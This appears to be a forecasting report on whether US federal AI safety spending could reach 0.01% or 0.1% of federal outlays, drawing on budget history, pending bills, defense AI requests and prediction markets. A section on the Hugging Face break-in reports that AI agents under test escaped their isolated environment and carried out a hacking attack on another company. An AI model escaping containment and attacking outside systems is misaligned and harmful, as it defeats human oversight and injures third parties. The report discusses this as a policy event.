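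The Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed and the semiconductor program clearly grew from a tiny share of the budget, or nothing, to at least 0.1% within four years. The semiconductor program qualifies by appropriations, since its payments came more slowly. NIH's biodefense research and the health department's AIDS spending came close. Counting only the three clear cases gives 3 successes in 210 chances, or 1.4%, and including the two close ones gives 5 in 105, or 4.8%. The base rate for AI safety reaching 0.1% by FY2030 is therefore about 1% to 5%.

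The same approach gives rates for other targets under the broad count:

| Target | Rise in share needed | Base rate | How the range was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% by FY2030 | 2.5-fold | 2% to 15% | Low: the rate for whole agencies. High: eight known cases in 105, doubled for overlooked small programs |
| 0.1% by FY2030 | 25-fold | 1% to 5% | Three cases in 210, or five in 105 |
| 0.1% by FY2036 | 25-fold | 2% to 12% | Two cases in 84, or five in 42, using ten-year periods |
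| 1% by FY2030 | 250-fold | 0.5% to 1% | The Manhattan Project alone, in 210 or 105 |

The eight cases for the first target are the five just named, NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, and a second four-year period of growth in AIDS spending. The low figure for FY2036 counts only AIDS and nuclear weapons, because spending on each was still above 0.1% of outlays ten years after it began to rise. It excludes Operation Warp Speed, which ended long before the ten-year mark.

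Spending under the narrow count would have to rise 230-fold to reach 0.1%. Biodefense and AIDS spending grew far less than that in four years, which leaves only the three programs that started from almost nothing as comparisons. The base rate for reaching 0.1% by FY2030 is therefore about 1% to 3%.

The least certain number in these calculations is how many concerns were prominent in each period. Someone who thinks AI is now among the two or three most prominent concerns would use a shorter list and get a higher rate. With two concerns per period, three to five successes in 42 chances would imply a 7% to 12% probability of reaching 0.1% by FY2030. But a shorter list should also exclude successes that were not among the top two concerns of their time, arguably including the semiconductor program.

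The three programs that clearly succeeded were also new efforts with their own money, rather than existing offices that grew by a steady percentage each year. If AI safety spending reaches 0.1% of the budget by FY2030, it will more likely be because Congress funds one very large new program than because CAISI and the existing research grants keep doubling.

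## What is pushing spending up or holding it down in late 2026

Congress had not funded a very large AI safety program by early December 2026. A cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents in July and a November election in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress made one easier to argue for. But President Trump can still veto new laws, agencies are running on last year's budgets, and people disagree about whether much more money could be spent well on AI safety.

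### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, they had been active on the internet for more than four days before the attack, which involved more than 17,600 hacking actions.

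Most of the fastest-growing federal programs followed a shock, so an event like this could start one. Congress reacted slowly at first. On 30 July, Branch (2026) complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the attack had not yet led to significant oversight. In August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). In another letter that month, 20 signatories urged the Speaker to hold hearings with AI companies' chief executives, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*.

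These letters asked for information rather than money. But Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, thought the attack showed that CAISI needs adequate resources, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*.

The anthrax letters that set off the rapid growth in biodefense research killed five people, whereas the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and mainly harmed another AI company. We should therefore expect a much weaker response, but it is too early to rule out a larger one. The administration wrote its FY2027 request before the attack, so the FY2028 request, due in February, is the first full budget that could reflect it.

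The White House had one earlier opportunity in late November, when it sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap funding law. Akin and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* report that the list includes missile defense, submarines, a moon program and a change to the rules on hemp products, but neither mentions AI safety.

AI companies have become less of an obstacle. Branch writes that they responded to the attack with voluntary partnerships on cybersecurity, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that by September some in the industry were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development. A company can support a pause or outside testing without asking Congress to pay for it. But someone would have to check that companies kept to a pause, and only the government could use classified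 information about weapons and hacking to do so.

### What the election changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of AI bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

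That figure is weak evidence of support for AI safety spending, because the question combined two subjects. Someone angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bill would count toward the 56% even if they had never thought about losing control of AI. Congress could also satisfy that voter without spending anything, by making data centers pay for the power lines they need.

The change in committee leaders is more direct evidence. Zoe Lofgren, who said in June that she would have voted for $100 million a year for CAISI, is in line to chair the House Science Committee. Her three priorities for legislation are AI, quantum technology and fusion, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. CAISI's supporters also have a new group to work with, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. More than two dozen House members from both parties have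 joined it, and it plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly after an AI incident, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

But the Science Committee can only authorize spending, and the Appropriations Committees decide the actual amounts. NSF received about half of its authorized amount for FY2026. At that rate, CAISI would get about $50 million from a $100 million authorization. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) could not confirm who would lead the Appropriations Committees.

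The annual defense policy bill also authorizes spending but does not provide the money. It authorizes $1.14 trillion, according to Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. AI safety provisions in the bill could give an agency new duties that it would have to staff from its existing budget.

Committees also compete for control of AI policy. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against such a panel to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost a challenge to the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

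A special panel could have drawn up a single plan for programs that now depend on many separate decisions, but it would not normally control appropriations, so its absence will not directly reduce spending. The Appropriations Committees divide their work among 12 subcommittees, and at least seven of them fund something in the broad count. CAISI, NSF and BIS share one bill, but the FDA, the Pentagon, NNSA, Homeland Security, NIH and NHTSA each depend on a different one. No single subcommittee could double the broad count without giving its own agencies a very large increase.

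### What the president can block

President Trump presents AI mainly as a race. Roll Call reported that at the United Nations in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sending a bill to the president in the first place usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans for that.

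The veto is a much greater obstacle to a new regulator than to a larger budget for an existing office. A bill creating a regulator would probably reach the president on its own, and he could easily veto it. An extra $50 million for CAISI would be a small item in a bill that also funds the Justice Department and NASA. In January 2026, Trump signed a bill that gave NSF more than twice what he had requested. He has also requested more money for CAISI, so his opposition to regulation does not extend to all spending on AI safety.

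Congress rejected Trump's proposed cuts to NIST as well as NSF. He requested about $833 million for NIST in FY2026, but Congress provided about $1.85 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Democratic majorities are even less likely to accept the similar cuts he has requested for FY2027.

Congress may find it harder to make agencies spend the money. The administration appears to be withholding science funds at several agencies, according to an analysis cited by FedScoop, and Lofgren wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent". For CAISI, that could simply mean changing "up to" $10 million to "no less than" $10 million.

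### Bills that would create new federal work

The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public.

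Other proposals would give smaller jobs to existing agencies. The table draws on Crowell & Moring and Roll Call, neither of which reports a budget for any of this work.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | New work for the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | A department to write rules and approve AI systems |
| Framework to control AI | Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed | An independent AI safety agency |
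| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Overseeing companies' safety duties; emergency orders to stop a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Senator Mark Warner | Testing and verifying models, led by NIST |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu | Ordering shutdowns after certain catastrophes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Representative Josh Gottheimer | NIST standards for using AI agents securely |

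The budgets of older regulators give some idea of what a new department might cost. If it had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $940 million budget, the broad count would rise from $291 million to about $1.2 billion, or 0.017% of FY2026 outlays. If it had the $1.7 billion budget of the Federal Aviation Administration's safety office, the count would rise to about 0.027% of outlays. Either budget would put spending well above 0.01% of outlays but far below 0.1%.

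The Sanders–Casar bill also divides people who worry about AI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing because it has sponsors from both parties, but it may be losing that advantage. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill to require more reporting of safety incidents and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. A stricter bill with only Democratic support could pass the House in 2027, then fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

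### The budget for FY2027

The current stopgap funding law is due to expire on 11 December, and by the end of November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward another stopgap on 3 December, but no extension had passed by 5 December.

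Negotiators were working toward a deal lasting until late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. The main dispute was over the war in Iran, where many Democrats wanted to ban spending on offensive operations. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

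A stopgap until late March would keep CAISI at last year's funding rate for half the fiscal year. It would have up to $5 million for those six months, compared with $13.5 million if Congress had enacted the president's request on time. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, still prefers a package that lasts until the fiscal year ends on 30 September. If that package simply extended last year's funding, CAISI would get no increase before FY2028.

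A stopgap lasting past 3 January could also raise spending. Akin points out that it would let the new Democratic majorities revisit the FY2027 spending levels. They could give CAISI more than the requested $27 million, though CAISI would have less time to spend it.

The military is less likely to have to wait for more money. Representative Joe Courtney expects the stopgap to include exceptions that raise defense spending above last year's level, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. An office with a small budget and no urgent deadline has a weaker claim to an exception than a submarine program with contracts to pay.

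Enforcement of AI chip export limits is the part of the broad count most likely to grow soon. In October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the resulting scandal led members of both parties to push for stricter export controls in the year-end defense bill. Those controls would give BIS more to enforce, and the Senate's spending bill already includes 83% of the increase the administration requested for the bureau. If enforcement received the same share of its requested increase, and a quarter of enforcement work concerned AI chips, spending on AI chip enforcement would rise from $31 million to about $68 million.

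That increase would be more than twice the one requested for CAISI, but it would do little to expand research on controlling AI.

### Whether more money could be used well

Skeptics point first to the shortage of experts, which already makes it hard for CAISI to hire. NIST also committed only three quarters of its AI money in FY2025, though it planned to use the rest later.

Skeptics also worry that nobody knows which research to pay for, because there is no proven way to keep advanced AI under human control. People still regularly get around chatbots' safeguards, so skeptics can reasonably ask what the money spent so far has achieved.

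Supporters reply that plenty of known work has no funding, including many of CAISI's tasks and the testing duties in Trump's June executive order. Researchers outside government also want to do more, judging by the strong response to AI Forge and the many proposals that NSF turns down.

They also argue that uncertain research can be worth paying for. A project with a 50% chance of helping has half the expected benefit of one that is certain to help, but that may still be far more than it costs. Physicists studied the atomic nucleus for years before anyone could use it to generate power. This is a good argument for funding some uncertain research, but it doesn't show how much to fund, since the best projects usually get money first and later ones are likely to be less promising.

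The effect of the expert shortage depends on how much money is added. Raising the broad count to 0.01% of FY2026 outlays would take another $449 million a year. At the costs used earlier, 100 more government specialists would take about $45 million, and 100 university projects of the size expected from AI Forge would take $190 million. The remaining $214 million could buy computing for both groups. It would be hard to recruit 100 specialists at government salaries, but a program of this size looks possible within a few years.

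Reaching 0.1% would take another $7.1 billion a year. Paying for the same specialists and projects would leave about $6.9 billion. Hiring alone could not use up that money, which would pay for about 15,000 people at CAISI's estimated cost per employee. Spending on computing could absorb it, because AI chips and data centers are expensive and companies already sell them in very large quantities.

However much computing is available, expert researchers still have to decide which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. A government that bought billions of dollars' worth of computing before it had enough people to use it would meet a spending target without making AI much safer. Training more researchers first would be slower but probably more useful, and grants and fellowships for that could start now.

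### Oversight that companies pay for

Congress could greatly increase oversight of AI without much federal spending, most simply by placing duties on companies. The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to report incidents, carry out ongoing safety assessments and undergo independent audits. Companies would pay for most of this work, but the government would need staff to read the reports and act on them.

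If ten companies each spent $20 million a year on audits and safety assessments, and the Commerce Department employed 40 people to supervise them at $454,000 per person, the department's work would cost about $18 million. Total spending on AI safety would rise by $218 million, but the broad count would include only the $18 million. The audit costs are invented, but under any law of this kind, the larger the share of the cost that companies pay, the less the law adds to federal spending.

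Private evaluators can hire faster than the government and pay more, but they may depend on the companies they judge. An evaluator that finds serious problems risks losing the client, so someone has to check the evaluators' work. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI do this by licensing them. The government would still need its own experts, though fewer than if it tested every model itself.

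A Department of Artificial Intelligence could also raise money by charging fees to approve AI systems, as the FDA does for medical devices. Neither Crowell & Moring nor Roll Call describes a fee in any of the current bills. There is some interest in making the industry pay for AI's effects. Warner has proposed using revenue connected with AI data centers for a national fund, but the money would help workers whose jobs AI disrupts rather than pay for safety work.

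States could also take on more of the work. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments and several attorney general offices. State investigations and rules could make AI companies more careful, but what states spend on this work would not count toward the federal total.

### The $46 billion defense request

The largest AI request in the FY2027 budget is for computing. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", data centers and AI chips that the government would own. That amount is about 1,700 times the $27 million the administration requested for CAISI and 158 times the total in the broad count.

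| Part of the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" supercomputers and secure data centers | $29.5 billion |
| Operations and maintenance through the military's information systems agency | $12.3 billion |
| Equipment for the same agency | $4.2 billion |

The request grew from very little, and its $4.2 billion line had no money in FY2025 or FY2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. An administration is therefore willing to ask for tens of billions of dollars for AI in a single year when it presents the spending as defense. It helps that companies already sell the chips and know how to build the data centers.

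Getting the money has been much harder. The $46 billion is part of the $350 billion defense package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation. Trump renewed his call for the package on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported it. On 5 December, White House budget director Russell Vought said that reconciliation would not be the path next year, though he still hoped to reach the same defense total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

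One of those could be the regular defense bill. The Senate's version would move nearly $69 billion of the package into ordinary appropriations, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk's list of priorities includes missile defense, drones and munitions, but not the AI data centers. The defense label made a huge request possible, but Congress had not agreed to fund it by early December.

If Congress funded the data centers, some of the money could support safety work. A Pentagon official said the new infrastructure would be essential for AI across the federal government, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Some tests for weapons dangers require classified material, and the "AI Arsenal" data centers would be secure enough to handle it. CAISI and NNSA could use them instead of building their own.

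Spending 1% of the $46 billion request on safety would add $460 million, raising the broad count from $291 million to $751 million, or just over 0.01% of FY2026 outlays. If Congress set aside 5% for safety, as it did for ethics in the Human Genome Project, safety would receive $2.3 billion. Raising the broad count to 0.1% of outlays would take about 15% of the request.

But these would be shares of a one-time purchase that the government would pay for over several years. CBO expects only about 4% of the full $350 billion package to be spent in the first year. At that rate, $460 million set aside for safety would add about $20 million to first-year spending. Once the data centers were complete, safety spending would fall unless Congress also funded the people and electricity to keep using them.

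AI safety has some official support. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security lists "assurance" as one of its four main aims, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. But Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found that the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed, mainly for the military, included no dedicated money for the AI software that the president's directives require. Lackey's company sells such software, so he could benefit from that funding. The gap he describes would still affect assurance, because reliability tests for AI systems would have to compete for money with military training and repairs.

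The Pentagon emphasizes military operations in its plans for the infrastructure and does not mention safety testing in its description of the $46 billion. Congress could require a minimum share for safety testing. Otherwise, officials would have good reason to give computing time to urgent military projects first, and outsiders would have no easy way to learn how much safety researchers had received.

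## Making a forecast that can be checked

Most public forecasts of federal AI safety spending come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Traders treat the price of a bet as a probability. In September 2025, they put the chance that the federal government would spend more than 0.1% of its budget on AI safety by 2028 at 12%. That question appeared in a list of related questions beside another Manifold question, *Will non-profit funding for AI safety reach 100 billion US dollars*.

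### What the existing markets show

| Market | Price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spends over 0.1% of its budget on AI safety by 2028 | 12% | Not listed | September to December 2025 |
| National governments together give over $100 million a year for AI alignment by 2030 | 81% | Not listed | September to December 2025 |
| Congress increases the AI Safety Institute's funding for FY2026 | 26% | 14 | July 2025 |
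| Someone funds a $10 billion AI alignment project before 2025 | 9% | 20 | December 2024 |

Manifold's 12% price deserves little weight. It was still exactly 12% in December 2025, while another price in the same list had moved from 17% to 27%, so probably nobody was trading in that market. The price also predates the Hugging Face attack and the 2026 election.

Prices for unlikely events on small markets also tend to be too high. Someone sure that the government would miss the target could pay 88 units of play money for a bet that returned 100, but few people bother for a gain of 14% after more than two years. About a month before the deadline of Manifold's market *Will a very large-scale AI alignment project be funded before 2025?*, the price implied a 16% chance that a project of at least $10 billion would be funded in time. Two weeks later it implied a 9% chance, though no such project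 was in sight.

The market on the institute's FY2026 funding did better. In Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024), the price fell from 34% with nine traders in September 2024 to 26% with 14 traders the following July. Congress then gave the center up to $10 million, the same as the year before. The traders were right to think an increase unlikely, but one result is little evidence of how accurate such prices usually are.

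Questions about regulation attract more forecasters. By July 2026, 820 people had contributed to *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. Their forecast was a 21% chance of a new safety requirement for AI companies during 2026. On Manifold's copy of the question, the probability was 37% with three traders and 26% with 34. News may explain part of that difference. One of the 34 was a bot that switched sides after it got a new estimate from a language model.

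### How the wording can decide the result

The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes traders who predict an event correctly and still lose because of a market's detailed rules. A similar dispute arose in Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute be announced* after the Commerce Department renamed the institute. The market's 65 traders disagreed about whether it had shut down. A moderator resolved the market NO because the new center looked like a reorganization of the old one. One trader objected that the center was arguably no longer about safety. Another had asked how a renaming would count, but the rules never covered it.

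The FY2026 funding market had much better rules, which excluded authorizations, specified the comparison year, and later accepted CAISI as the institute's successor. Even so, MeriTalk described the FY2026 agreement as providing up to $10 million "to expand" the center. A trader could read that as $10 million on top of existing funding, which would make the answer YES. The better reading is that $10 million was the whole amount, so the answer is NO.

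The 81% price for $100 million in alignment funding depends even more on definitions. A narrow definition would count only research on making AI systems pursue their operators' goals. The UK AI Security Institute runs an international fund for such research, which totals just over £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropists. A broad definition would count the entire budgets of government AI safety institutes. The UK and US institutes together receive about $90 million to $100 million a year, so adding Canada's and Singapore's budgets would probably bring the total above $100 million already.

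The question about a thousandth of the budget has the same problem. Suppose Congress gives the Pentagon $10 billion for FY2028 to build secure data centers for "trustworthy AI", and reserves $500 million of it for safety tests. The rest of the broad count stays at $291 million, and total outlays are $8.07 trillion.

- One judge counts the full $10 billion, because its stated purpose is to make AI secure and trustworthy. The total is $10.3 billion, or 0.13% of outlays, and the answer is YES.
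- Another judge counts only the $500 million for tests. The total is $791 million, or just under 0.01% of outlays, and the answer is NO.

Both judges could cite the question's title to defend their decisions. "By 2028" is unclear too, since it could mean before January 2028, by the end of that year, or by the end of FY2028. Anyone betting on the market should check whether its full rules settle these points.

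### A version that can be settled

The rules below would turn the title into a question that different judges should answer in the same way.

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Will federal funding for AI safety exceed 0.1% of total outlays in FY2027 or FY2028? |
| What counts | The broad count, including enforcement of AI chip export limits. Data centers, cyber defense and AI for agencies' own use count only if an official document reserves a stated sum for safety research or testing |
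| Stage of spending | Budget authority, counted in the first year agencies can use it. Include supplemental and reconciliation money, subtract rescissions, and do not subtract fees |
| Size of the budget | Total outlays in the Monthly Treasury Statement for September of the same year |
| Documents | Appropriations laws, their explanatory statements, and agency budget justifications published by 30 June 2029 |
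| Missing figures | Keep the central estimate for FY2026 unless an official document gives a newer figure for the AI work itself |
| Renamed offices | Follow the work, whatever the office is called |
| Classified programs | Leave out, unless the government publishes the amount |
| Who decides | Three people with federal budget experience, named in advance, who have not bet on the question. The majority decides and publishes its calculations |

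The Treasury statement is a good source for the size of the budget because it is official, prompt and exact. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses it to settle a question about federal spending and cites FY2024 outlays of $6,751,552 million.

Budget authority is easier to check than outlays because Congress publishes it in laws, while agencies rarely report payments for individual programs. Outlays also come later, so they are less likely to reach a given amount by a given date.

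The rule for missing figures prevents the count from growing because of an assumption alone. The central estimate for reliability tests of military AI assumes that they account for 1% of yearly spending on AI contracts. Five forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the total US public spending on AI-related contracts* (2025) expected that spending to reach $78.2 billion in 2029. One percent of that is $782 million, which would bring the broad count above 0.01% of outlays even if testing did not increase.

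To pass 0.1% in FY2028, the broad count would have to rise by about $7.8 billion. The answer would therefore be NO unless the judges found a few very large new programs, and they would not need to settle every small item.

### Building the forecast

The base rate for reaching 0.1% of outlays by FY2030 is about 1% to 5%. Halving the time available roughly halves the chance, so the base rate for FY2028 is about 0.5% to 2.5%. The next step is to estimate the chance of each way of reaching 0.1%. The probabilities below are illustrative judgments that readers can replace with their own.

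**An emergency package after a disaster.** This route needs an AI disaster bad enough for Congress to pass an emergency spending law, and the law must put more than $8 billion into work that counts. The Hugging Face attack led to letters but no money, so the disaster would have to be much worse. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 10% by FY2028 and 20% by FY2030. Most of the emergency money might go to repairs, victims and cyber defense, so suppose one package in ten puts enough into AI safety. The route then has a 1% chance of working by FY2028 and 2% by FY2030.

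**A new department or a very large research program.** In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the government would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Creating a department is a bigger step, and President Trump could veto it until he leaves office on that date. A new president would have most of 2029 to sign a law that affects FY2030. Suppose the chance of a new department or program is 2% in time for FY2028 and 20% in time for FY2030.

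Few versions of a regulator would be large enough, because spending 0.1% of federal outlays would take about five times the budget of the Federal Aviation Administration's safety office. If one in twenty were that large, the chance of reaching that level through a regulator would be 0.1% by FY2028 and 1% by FY2030.

**Ordinary growth.** Existing programs would have to more than double every year until FY2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged Congress to double non-defense AI research funding every year, to reach $16 billion in FY2025. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the government invested about $3.3 billion that year, a fifth of the goal. The commission could cite rivalry with China, and it was asking for AI research of every kind. A 0.1% chance that safety spending grows enough by FY2030 seems generous, and the chance by FY2028 is close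 to zero.

**A loose definition** is a possible route only if the question's wording is vague. Congress would have to provide more than $8 billion in one year for government AI data centers or similar projects, and the judge would have to count that money. Seven traders in Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* gave a 77% chance that one of the two countries would start a public AI project of at least $10 billion by 2030. For the US alone, the assumed chance of enough money is 30% by FY2028 and 50% by FY2030.

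Some judges would count the money as safety spending. In the comments on Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, one trader argued that a military satellite network could qualify as such an initiative because it depended on AI. If one judge in ten accepted the money as safety spending, this route would have a 3% chance by FY2028 and a 5% chance by FY2030.

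#### Combining the routes

Simply adding the percentages could count the same future twice, since a disaster might produce both an emergency package and a new department. To avoid that, treat each percentage as the chance that a route works when the ones before it have failed. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the chance that every route fails, and the rest is the chance of reaching the target. For 0.1% by FY2030 under the strict rules:

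1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 3%

With a vague question, the loose definition is one more route that has to fail:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

The base rate serves as a check on this multiplication, and 3% is well inside its range of 1% to 5%. The base rate is not one of the factors multiplied, because the past cases used to calculate it already include emergencies and new programs.

For FY2028, the same method gives 1% under the strict rules and 4% with vague wording. The market's 12% is three times the higher figure. Giving the market a tenth of the weight would raise the 4% forecast to about 5%.

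### An easier target

For federal spending on AI safety to reach 0.01% of outlays by FY2030, it would have to grow to about $880 million a year. That is three times the present broad count, which changes how likely each route is to reach the target.

An emergency package would no longer have to be huge, so suppose half of such packages would be large enough to meet the target. A new department with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget would also pass the target, but it might not reach full size by FY2030, so suppose half of new departments and programs would grow large enough in time. With a 20% chance of a disaster and a 20% chance of a new department or program, each route has a 10% chance of meeting the target.

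Reaching the threshold through ordinary growth becomes possible but is still difficult. If CAISI received $100 million, BIS got most of its requested increase and AI Forge grew to $45 million a year, the broad count would reach about $460 million, half the amount required. If FY2027 funding stays flat, the count would have to grow 45% a year for the next three years. The 8% estimate allows for the possibility that several agencies grow quickly at the same time.

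If the forecast is worded vaguely, almost any large defense AI program would satisfy it, so the result would depend mostly on the judge. Suppose one judge in five would count such a program.

| Route | 0.1% by FY2028 | 0.1% by FY2030 | 0.01% by FY2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency package | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| New department or large program | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Ordinary growth | Near zero | 0.1% | 8% |
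| **Total, strict rules** | **1%** | **3%** | **25%** |
| Loose definition | 3% | 5% | 20% |
| **Total, vague wording** | **4%** | **8%** | **40%** |

The 25% estimate is above the 2% to 15% base rate for this target. That base rate assumes that AI is one of five to ten prominent national concerns. After the 2026 election, AI looks more like one of the top two, which would raise the base rate to roughly 20% to 40%. The same argument supports raising the 3% estimate for the harder target, but less strongly, because nobody has proposed a safety program that could use $8 billion a year.

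Informed people will disagree most about the assumed chance of a disaster. Under the strict rules, someone who puts that chance at 50% by FY2030 instead of 20% would forecast 6% for the harder target and 38% for the easier one.

### Signs that should change the forecast

The next table shows roughly how far each event should move the two FY2030 forecasts under the strict rules. The sizes are illustrative too.

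| When | Sign | 0.1% by FY2030, now 3% | 0.01% by FY2030, now 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Another stopgap, into January or March | No change | No change |
| By spring 2027 | Final FY2027 law gives CAISI $50 million or more | No change | 29% |
| By spring 2027 | CAISI stays near $10 million | No change | 22% |
| 1 February 2027 or later | FY2028 request includes $500 million or more in new AI safety money | 5% | 43% |
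| 1 February 2027 or later | FY2028 request includes no such money | No change | 23% |
| About 12 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force recommends licensing or mandatory reporting, and names an agency to run it | No change | 28% |
| October 2027 | A year passes without an AI disaster | Just under 3% | 23% |
| January 2029 | The new president has promised an AI regulator | 5% | 35% |
| Any time | A disaster makes an emergency spending law nearly certain | 11% | 59% |
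| Any time | A law creates an AI department or a very large safety program | 7% | 59% |

Another stopgap should not change the forecast because forecasters already expect one. Akin reports that Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants to leave the FY2027 decisions to the new Congress. A full-year stopgap, one of four scenarios in Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026), would be worse for spending growth because it would block most increases.

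Before a scheduled event, the possible revisions to a forecast, weighted by their probabilities, should roughly cancel out. If there is a 10% chance that the FY2028 request raises the forecast by 18 points, there should be a 90% chance that it lowers the forecast by 2 points. A forecaster who expects the request to raise the forecast on average should raise it now.

Some news will look more important than it is. A law that authorized $100 million for CAISI without appropriating it would raise the 25% forecast by about one percentage point. Renaming the center again or changing how agencies tally their AI research should have no effect. If Congress funded the Pentagon's data centers without reserving money for safety, the strict forecasts would not change, but the vague version of the 0.1% forecast would rise from 8% to about 13%, because only the judge's decision would remain uncertain.

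### A question with an early answer

Nobody can score a forecast about FY2030 for years, so it helps to add one that Congress will settle within months. Metaculus' *Research Agencies Outlook* (2025) is a good model. In September 2025, 15 of the site's most accurate forecasters predicted the budgets of NSF and NIH for three fiscal years. They forecast appropriations and obligations separately, explained their reasoning, and gave ranges they thought had a 50% chance of containing the result.

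The forecasters' middle estimate for NSF's FY2026 appropriation was $8.32 billion, with a range of $7.78 billion to $8.78 billion. The president had requested $3.9 billion, the House had proposed $7 billion and the Senate $9 billion. The forecasters gave the request little weight, because Congress had rejected similar cuts in Trump's first term, and leaned toward the Senate's figure. Congress provided $8.75 billion, just inside the range. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* rounded this to $8.8 billion, which is just outside it, so anyone writing a forecast question should also specify how precise the deciding figure must be.

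A similar forecast for CAISI's FY2027 appropriation might have a middle estimate of $20 million and a 50% range of $10 million to $27 million. The low end allows for a full-year stopgap, and the high end is the president's request. The actual amount will probably appear in the explanatory statement for the final law in the first half of 2027. If the amount is again written as "up to" a figure, the forecast should be scored against that figure.
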